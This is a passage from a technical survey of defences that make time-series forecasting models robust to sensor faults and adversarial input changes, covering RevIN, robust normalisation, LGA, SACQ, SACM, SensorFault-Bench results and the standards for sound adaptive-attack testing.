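RevIN also guarantees that some attacks succeed, because it makes the model follow false growth in demand just as it follows real growth. Adding the same amount to every reading leaves the rescaled window unchanged, so the forecast rises by exactly that amount. Multiplying every reading by a positive factor multiplies the forecast by almost exactly the same factor, with a tiny difference caused by the constant that prevents division by zero. The model-free attack of Anand and Pappas assumes that the forecaster responds in this way, and RevIN makes the assumption true for any network.

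### Replacing the mean and standard deviation

In *Noise or Signal?*, Fu and Yang (2025) replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the readings from their median. They multiply the MAD by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The spike of 7.5 then hardly affects the other 95 readings. With DLinear on electricity data, RevIN raised the MSE from 13.3 to 104.0, while the median version gave 12.9.

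The drawback of rescaling with the median and MAD is that a spike of 100 standard deviations reaches the network at nearly full size. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, no rescaled value in a 96-step window can exceed √95, or about 9.7, because a larger spike also inflates σ. With the median and MAD, it would therefore make sense to clip the rescaled inputs as well. *NoRIN* notes that the published extensions of RevIN all still transform each reading as *ax* + *b*, which can shift and stretch the window but can't bring one extreme reading closer to the rest.

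The MAD also fails when more than half the readings in a window are identical, as with a pump that is usually off. The MAD is then zero, and dividing by it produces enormous values. Fu and Yang measured the average ratio of standard deviation to MAD in each dataset and interpreted high values as evidence of extreme outliers. On the electricity data the ratio is about 500 million, which outliers alone could hardly produce, so many of the windows probably have a MAD near zero.

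They also give reasons to keep the sensitive version. A spike may be the first sign of a more volatile period, in which case a larger σ is useful. In skewed data, the median can lie well below the average that a forecast should match. They tried choosing between the two versions for each dataset, based on how often the series changes abruptly, but this did worse than using the median version throughout. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* that several of RevIN's components are redundant or even harmful.

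A different approach also forecasts from dates and times, which false readings can't change. Wang, Qi and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Power of Timestamps for Robust Time Series Forecasting*, use attention to estimate the past and future from timestamps alone, then combine this estimate with the ordinary forecast. But the timestamps give only the shape of a normal day, so the method has to rescale that shape to the current level, which it can learn only from the readings.

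### Attention with a learned distance

A transformer's attention gives more weight to positions that resemble the current one. *Elliptical Attention*, which covers language and vision, explains that standard attention measures this resemblance with Euclidean distance, so contaminated inputs can distort the weights. The paper's method stretches some directions of the feature space so that differences along them count more.

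*Local Geometry Attention for Time Series Forecasting Under Realistic Corruptions* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to forecasting. Its method, LGA, learns a separate distance measure for each query (the position gathering information). LGA is based on the theory of local Gaussian processes, which predict a value from nearby examples.

The distance measure affects how much a spike changes a block's weight. Suppose the weight of a past block is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d is its distance from the query. If a spike moves a perfectly matching block by 3 along one direction, its weight falls from 1 to 0.01, and the network loses a useful example. If the learned measure counts squared differences in that direction at a tenth of their usual value, the weight falls only to 0.64. The block still contains the spike, though, so better weights can't remove the false reading.

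### TSRBench

Kim and colleagues tested LGA on TSRBench, a benchmark they built for spikes and level shifts. An unrelated benchmark for reasoning about time series is also called TSRBench. *Twice Upon a Time* (2026) uses the reasoning benchmark to score answers to questions, so its results are not evidence about LGA.

According to its software page, *TSRBench*, the forecasting benchmark bases its disturbances on the extreme values of each series. An algorithm uses these values to find a threshold that readings would exceed with a set probability, from 0.16% at the mildest of the five levels to 0.01% at the most severe. For a normally distributed series, these thresholds would be about 2.9 and 3.7 standard deviations. The disturbances are therefore far smaller than those in the tests of Zhao and colleagues, where the last reading was typically wrong by about 16 standard deviations.

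Disturbances are also more frequent and longer at higher severity levels. At the mildest, a level shift begins every 500 steps on average and lasts 6 steps. At the most severe, one begins every 125 steps on average and lasts 15, so about 12% of readings belong to a shift, and roughly the same share of windows end inside one. Spikes begin as often as level shifts, and they rise and fall exponentially. The combined test also includes single-step impulses. Scaling each disturbance to its own series is clearly better than using arbitrary sizes, but sensor errors do not necessarily follow the extremes of the quantity being measured.

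Kim and colleagues report that LGA consistently beats other transformers and a linear model on this benchmark. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method in *SACQ*, separately compared three versions of PatchTST: the original, one with LGA, and one with their own output stage. They trained all three on clean data with a window of 512 steps. The table gives the MSE on clean inputs and at the most severe level, averaged over horizons from 96 to 720 steps.

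| Dataset | PatchTST | With LGA | With SACQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 0.353 → 0.839 | 0.351 → 0.734 | 0.346 → 0.733 |
| ETTm2 | 0.256 → 0.431 | 0.257 → 0.421 | 0.251 → 0.367 |
| Weather | 0.225 → 0.491 | 0.227 → 0.454 | 0.223 → 0.287 |

LGA lowered the error under severe disturbance by 13% on ETTm1, 8% on the weather data and 2% on ETTm2, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Even with LGA, severe disturbance doubled the error on two of the three datasets.

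SACQ does better on ETTm2 and far better on the weather data. PatchTST normally turns its summary of the window into the whole forecast with one linear layer. SACQ first makes a rough forecast in the same way. Each block of future steps then uses attention to look up relevant parts of the past and computes a correction. The final forecast for a block is

rough forecast + α · correction

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each block. When Cheng, Xu and colleagues added spikes to the input, α rose, so the model relied more on the correction. The rough forecast still passes through in full, however, and nothing in the formula limits its size.

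The comparison also can't show how much of the gain comes from the new output stage, because Cheng, Xu and colleagues trained SACQ with a different loss. This loss is β²·log cosh(e/β), where e is the forecast error and β is half the median absolute error in the current batch. Like the Huber loss, it limits the influence of large errors. Training the original PatchTST with this loss and testing it on the same disturbed inputs would separate the two effects. The paper's link to its code is a placeholder, which makes the results hard to check.

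### Restricting the network on noisy windows

The capacity modulation of Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation*, acts only during training. It builds on dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off some of a network's internal values so that it can't memorise details. Ordinary dropout switches off the same share for every window. This method, SACM, switches off more for windows that look noisy:

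1. It removes a straight-line trend from the window and computes the strength of each frequency.
2. It keeps the dominant frequencies and weakens the rest. The cut-off depends on how flat the spectrum is, since noise spreads its energy evenly while regular cycles concentrate it.
3. It rebuilds the window from what remains. The average absolute difference from the original is the noise score.
4. It compares the scores within each training batch and gives windows with higher scores a higher dropout rate.

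Zhong and colleagues show that dropout at a rate *p* acts roughly like a penalty on the network's sensitivity, with a strength proportional to p/(1 − p). Raising the rate from 10% to 50% makes the penalty nine times as strong. The scoring and dropout are both off at prediction time, so the forecaster runs as fast as before.

SACM was tested with nine forecasters on synthetic series with Gaussian noise, heavy-tailed noise and missing values at five noise levels. On average, it lowered the MSE by about 46% for Informer, an early long-range transformer, but by only 0.8% to 2.9% for PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeMixer. The table gives the MSE with and without SACM for three models at two noise levels.

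| Forecaster | Noise level 0.1 | Noise level 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.966 → 0.514 | 0.841 → 0.470 |
| Crossformer | 0.450 → 0.386 | 0.411 → 0.370 |
| PatchTST | 0.542 → 0.529 | 0.571 → 0.561 |

Informer gained about as much under mild noise as under strong noise (47% and 44%). If SACM mainly protected against noise, the gain should grow with the noise. More likely, Informer was overfitting at every noise level and the extra dropout corrected this. The later models overfit less and so had less to gain. SACM reduced MSE by an average of 6.7% on nine real forecasting datasets.

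The errors of Informer and Crossformer also fall as the noise rises, even without SACM. The inflated standard deviation used for scaling may again be the reason, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

The noise score relies on useful patterns being concentrated in a few frequencies. A real but sudden change of level spreads its energy over many frequencies, so SACM may restrict learning from windows that show how demand responds to a shock. But a false daily cycle would look like a clean signal.

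### Which designs have faced an attacker

None of the attack studies cited here proposes decomposition as a defence. In their overview of defences for time-series models, Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues list adversarial training, detectors, and purification, which uses a generative model to remove the perturbation from the input.

Some forecasters that contain these components have faced attacks, as the table shows.

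| Design | Random noise, outliers or faults | Adversarial changes to the input |
|---|---|---|
| Moving-average split | Autoformer, FEDformer, DLinear, TimeMixer | DLinear |
| RobustSTL | Tests of the decomposition only | None reported |
| Instance normalisation | PatchTST, iTransformer and others | PatchTST, iTransformer |
| LGA | TSRBench | None reported |
| SACQ | TSRBench, spikes and gaps in training data | None reported |
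| SACM | Noise and missing values | None reported |

The attacks on DLinear, PatchTST and iTransformer succeeded, so neither a moving average nor instance normalisation is a sufficient defence. These results don't show whether either component made a model more or less vulnerable. Testing that would require attacking the same network with and without the component. Nguyen and colleagues also tested FEDformer and TimeMixer against backdoor attacks, but those depend on poisoned training data.

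A future test of the more robust components would need a query-based search as well as PGD. A median of 25 readings passes the gradient only to the middle one, so PGD gets no signal from the other 24, even though moving several of them together would shift the median. RobustSTL solves an optimisation problem with absolute values, whose solution can stay fixed under small changes to the input and then jump. Both could produce the kind of gradient masking suspected in TimeMoE, so a low error under PGD alone would be weak evidence of robustness.

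## Which defences hold up when tested side by side?

In SensorFault-Bench, Windmann and colleagues' benchmark of simulated sensor faults, no defence helped every model on every dataset. Adversarial training and training on noisy data helped most when faults distorted the recorded values. Ensembles lowered the error most consistently, while RevIN usually made forecasts more sensitive to faults. None of the studies cited here compares as many defences under deliberate attack, and few defences have been tested against an attacker who knows about them.

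### How SensorFault-Bench works

The benchmark has four forecasting tasks, each with 96 hours of input:

- Beijing air: fine-particle pollution at one station over the next 6 hours, from 12 channels.
- Wind turbine: the power output of one turbine over the next 6 hours, from 65 channels.
- ETTh1: all seven channels of the transformer data over the next 96 hours.
- Traffic: lane occupancy at 862 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area over the next 96 hours.

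Windmann and colleagues disturb the input in eight ways. The table shows each fault at full severity, in standard deviations of the training data.

| Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|
| Drift | Adds 0.75 to every reading |
| Attenuation | Shrinks standardised readings to a quarter of their size |
| Noise | Adds random errors with a standard deviation of 1 |
| Spike | Adds 7.5 at one time step |
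| Time stretch | Slows half the window to a fifth of its speed |
| Time compression | Speeds up half the window tenfold, then repeats the final reading |
| Stuck sensor | Repeats one reading for the rest of the window |
| Missing data | Fills half the window with the last valid reading |

Each test window gets a random severity between zero and the level in the table. Missing data always affects every channel. The other faults affect one channel at the lowest severities and about half the channels at the highest.

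For each model, Windmann and colleagues report the clean MSE, the MSE under the fault that harms that model most, and the degradation ratio between the two. Two models' errors under faults may therefore come from different faults.

The effect of each defence is measured by training the same forecaster with and without it and taking the difference in results. Up to 40 settings are tried for each version, and the one with the lowest error on clean validation data is kept, because an operator may not know which faults to expect. This rule probably selects weak versions of some defences, since training with strong noise or a large attack budget tends to raise the error on clean data.

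One of the seven defences, fault augmentation, adds simulated faults to the training data. It uses seven faults that are not among the eight test faults, including gradual drift, amplified signals, clipped readings and packet loss, because training on the test faults would show only that a model can learn those faults. Some of the seven are still close to the test faults. For example, simulated packet loss repeats the last valid reading in short bursts, much as the missing-data fault does for longer periods.

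### Undefended models

The table gives the clean MSE, the MSE under the worst fault, and their ratio in brackets. The naive forecaster repeats the last value on the first two datasets and the previous day on the other two.

| Forecaster | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
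| DLinear | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
| TSMixer | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
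| PatchTST | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

In Windmann and colleagues' test, the model that is most accurate on clean data never has an MSE under faults more than 8% above that of the best model. They stress that low clean error can hide sharp degradation, as it does for PatchTST on Traffic, where its ratio is much higher than ModernTCN's. Even there, PatchTST's MSE under faults is only 0.031 higher, and its clean MSE is 0.122 lower. ModernTCN would have the lower average error only if faults this harmful were present more than about 80% of the time. These faults are far milder than the ones in *TS-Fault*, where clean accuracy didn't predict which model would do best under large false shifts.

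The ratios for the two single-target datasets understate the harm when the target's own sensor fails. On the Beijing data, noise reaches the target's channel in about 27% of test windows. The last-value forecaster uses only that channel's history, so its overall MSE rise of 0.124 comes from those windows, where its MSE rises by about 0.46 and more than doubles.

Noise usually does the most harm on the single-target datasets, while stuck sensors and missing data do the most harm on ETTh1 and Traffic. The choice of target explains at least part of this difference. When Windmann and colleagues forecast only the oil temperature in ETTh1, at the same 96-hour horizon, the worst fault changed to noise or attenuation for all seven models. Also shortening the horizon to 6 hours raised the ratios to between 5.6 and 7.5, mainly because the clean MSE fell to about 0.02, so a ratio from one task can't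 be used as a benchmark for another.

Chronos-2, the only pretrained model in the test, does no better than repeating the last value on the single-target datasets. On ETTh1 and Traffic it has the highest ratio, and a stuck sensor is the fault that harms its forecasts most. Windmann and colleagues suggest that this is because a zero-shot model has to infer from the window alone whether a flat stretch is a fault or normal behaviour. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by, for instance, marking the frozen readings for the model.

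Differences between training runs can matter more than differences between models. Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and tuning with three random seeds. For every dataset, the best-scoring model on each measure was the same in all three runs. But PatchTST's ratio on the Beijing data was 1.38 in the first run, 3.46 in the second and 1.35 in the third, although its clean MSE hardly changed. In the second run, tuning had selected a version that performed badly on spikes.

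Fourteen of the PatchTST settings from that run had a clean validation loss within 3% of the best. Spikes were the worst fault for four of them, and these four had an average ratio of 2.39, while the other ten averaged 1.33. An operator might gain more by testing several similarly accurate settings under simulated faults than by adding any of the seven defences.

### The seven defences

The table shows how each defence changed the ratio, the clean MSE and the MSE under the worst fault, in that order. Negative numbers are improvements. The figures are averages over DLinear, GRU, ModernTCN, TSMixer and PatchTST, except in the RevIN row, which leaves out PatchTST because it already normalises each window.

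| Defence | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | −0.136 / 0.004 / −0.038 | −0.059 / −0.005 / −0.026 | 0.000 / −0.005 / −0.005 | 0.023 / −0.020 / −0.016 |
| Randomised training | −0.146 / 0.026 / −0.018 | −0.036 / −0.003 / −0.016 | −0.004 / 0.009 / 0.008 | 0.011 / −0.007 / −0.003 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.001 / 0.002 / 0.003 | −0.002 / 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.000 / −0.001 / −0.001 | −0.021 / 0.011 / 0.008 |
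| Ensemble | 0.007 / −0.009 / −0.009 | −0.023 / −0.007 / −0.016 | −0.005 / −0.005 / −0.007 | −0.019 / −0.017 / −0.037 |
| Adaptive robust loss | −0.024 / 0.001 / −0.005 | 0.144 / 0.040 / 0.102 | 0.001 / 0.033 / 0.037 | −0.007 / 0.075 / 0.100 |
| RevIN | 0.053 / 0.005 / 0.025 | 0.110 / −0.001 / 0.037 | 0.124 / −0.045 / 0.010 | 0.267 / −0.063 / 0.071 |
| Fault augmentation | −0.039 / 0.005 / −0.007 | −0.019 / −0.001 / −0.008 | −0.001 / 0.003 / 0.002 | −0.025 / −0.013 / −0.026 |

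PGD adversarial training and randomised training reduce the ratio most on the two datasets where distorted values do the most harm, and this held for all three seeds. The gains are moderate. On the Beijing data, PGD training lowers the five models' average ratio from 1.38 to about 1.25. DLinear, whose weights shrink under this training, improves most. Its ratio falls from 1.63 to 1.29, with almost no change in clean error.

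Randomised training also lowered TSMixer's ratio on the Beijing data by 0.038, but it raised the clean MSE from 0.359 to 0.464 and the MSE under faults from 0.414 to 0.517.

On Traffic, PGD training has the opposite effect, raising the average ratio while lowering both clean error and error under faults. TSMixer's clean MSE fell by 0.061 and its MSE under faults by 0.031, so its ratio rose even though both errors improved. The average ratio rose with all three seeds, but the models that caused the rise varied by seed. PatchTST's ratio went up with one seed and down with the other two, and the GRU's did the reverse. The drop in error under faults is also uncertain, because that error rose by 0.012 with one seed.

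Fault augmentation lowered the average ratio the most on Traffic, but only because it helped PatchTST, the most fault-sensitive of the five models there. In the main run, it lowered PatchTST's ratio by 0.174 and raised the average ratio of the other four models by about 0.01. The other two seeds showed the same pattern. On the wind-turbine data, whether fault augmentation raised or lowered the average ratio depended on the seed.

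Ensembles, which combine the forecasts of several trained models, lowered the average clean MSE in all 12 combinations of dataset and seed, and the average MSE under faults in 11 of them. The exception was the Beijing data with one seed, where PatchTST's ratio rose from 1.35 to 1.91. That ensemble may have included some of the versions that react badly to spikes.

RevIN raised the average ratio and the average MSE under faults on every dataset with every seed. Windmann and colleagues suspect this is because RevIN is sensitive to lasting faults. It can still be worth using where it improves clean forecasts. On Traffic, it lowers the clean MSE by 0.063 and raises the MSE under faults by 0.071, so it reduces the average error unless faults this harmful are present almost half the time. It offers no comparable gain in clean accuracy on the single-target datasets.

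Randomised smoothing had almost no effect on the first three datasets. On Traffic, its lower ratio comes mainly from PatchTST, whose MSE rose by 0.059 on clean data and by 0.046 under faults. DLinear's results on Traffic stayed the same to three decimal places, as expected when averaging a linear model over random noise.

Training with an adaptive robust loss raised the error under faults on three of the four datasets. The benchmark doesn't suit this defence well, because such losses limit the influence of false targets in training, while the benchmark's faults are in the test inputs. The benchmark also evaluates forecasts by squared error, which favours models trained with squared loss.

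Some defences do better when the operator knows which faults to expect. Windmann and colleagues repeated the selection using validation data with faults, and this changed the chosen version in 18 of 28 searches. Fault augmentation then reduced the ratio on Traffic by 0.065 instead of 0.025, and randomised training reduced it on the wind-turbine data by 0.081 instead of 0.036. RevIN still raised the average ratio on ETTh1 and Traffic.

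### What the benchmark leaves out

SensorFault-Bench tests one fault at a time, although a failing sensor can drift and lose data at the same time. It also uses no recordings of real failures. Windmann and colleagues based the fault types on documented cases, but they set the severities to make datasets comparable rather than to match how often such faults occur. They advise operators to check any result against faults recorded on their own system.

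The benchmark also excludes adversarial attacks. A fixed set of perturbed windows couldn't replace them, because each defence changes which inputs do the most harm and therefore needs its own attacks.

### What a sound test against attacks requires

Research on image classifiers shows that a weak test can easily make a defence look strong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye and others, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences, even though their developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

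An adaptive attack has to target the finished defence. If the developers later change the defence, they need a new attack, much as a model tuned on its test data needs new test data. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and concluded that testers can't automate such attacks.

Randomised defences need extra care in testing because, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), randomising either the network or its input also randomises the gradients. Suppose the forecast's true derivative with respect to each reading is 0.05, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each derivative. A single gradient then has the correct sign for only about 60% of readings, so a single-step attack moves a linear forecast about 20% as far as the worst perturbation of the same size would. Averaging 100 gradients gives the correct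 sign for more than 99% of readings and recovers almost the full effect. A test that uses one gradient could therefore make the defence look five times as strong as it is.

Researchers often look for five signs of gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a defence that shows none of these signs may still depend on masking.

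*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats greater weakness to a black-box attack than to PGD as a strong sign of gradient masking. TimeMoE shows this pattern, which a test with gradient attacks alone would have missed. Testers should therefore run several types of attack and keep the worst result for each window before averaging. If one attack produces errors of 1.0 and 0.2 on two windows and another produces 0.2 and 1.0, each averages 0.6, but an attacker who picks the stronger attack for each window achieves an average of 1.0.

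A sound test also reports the error on clean data and, for a detector, the false-alarm rate. Perturbation budgets need units that an operator can interpret, such as standard deviations or metres per second. Without units, a budget of 0.1 could mean a tenth of a standard deviation, a tenth of the full range or a 10% change in each reading.

The table applies these requirements to the main defences against attack. A dash means that the defence adds no randomness of its own or that the requirement doesn't apply.

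| Defence and study | Adaptive attack | Averaging over randomness | Several attack types | Clean error | Budget in clear units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training for wind power, Heinrich and colleagues | Yes, but PGD had a single start | – | Several goals, plus random noise | Yes | Yes, about 0.5 metres per second |
| Detection and cleaning, Ilbert and colleagues | No, attacks used only the ordinary forecaster | – | Different sizes and numbers of altered readings | Yes | Yes, 10% to 40% of the range |
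| Min–max training, Liu and colleagues | Probably, but not stated | – | Yes, two | Yes | Yes, half the largest past value |
| Randomised training and smoothing, Yoon and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Gradient attacks and a false new reading | Yes, for point forecasts | Yes, relative changes |
| MorphStrata, Bhardwaj and colleagues | No | No | Yes, but all gradient-based | No | Yes, up to half the range |
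| TimeGuard, Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | – | Yes, including random triggers | Yes | Yes, share of altered channels |
| LGA, SACQ and SACM | No attack | – | No attack | Yes | – |

TimeGuard meets the requirements best, but it protects against poisoned training data, not changes to the live input. For live inputs, the tests by Yoon and colleagues come closest to meeting them, although a gradient-free search might find more harmful changes.

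Such a search would be easy to add to most of these studies, because it needs only the defended system's forecasts. If it raised the error more than the gradient attack did within the same budget, the published error under attack would be too low. Even if it didn't, the defence could still fail against an attack designed for that defence.
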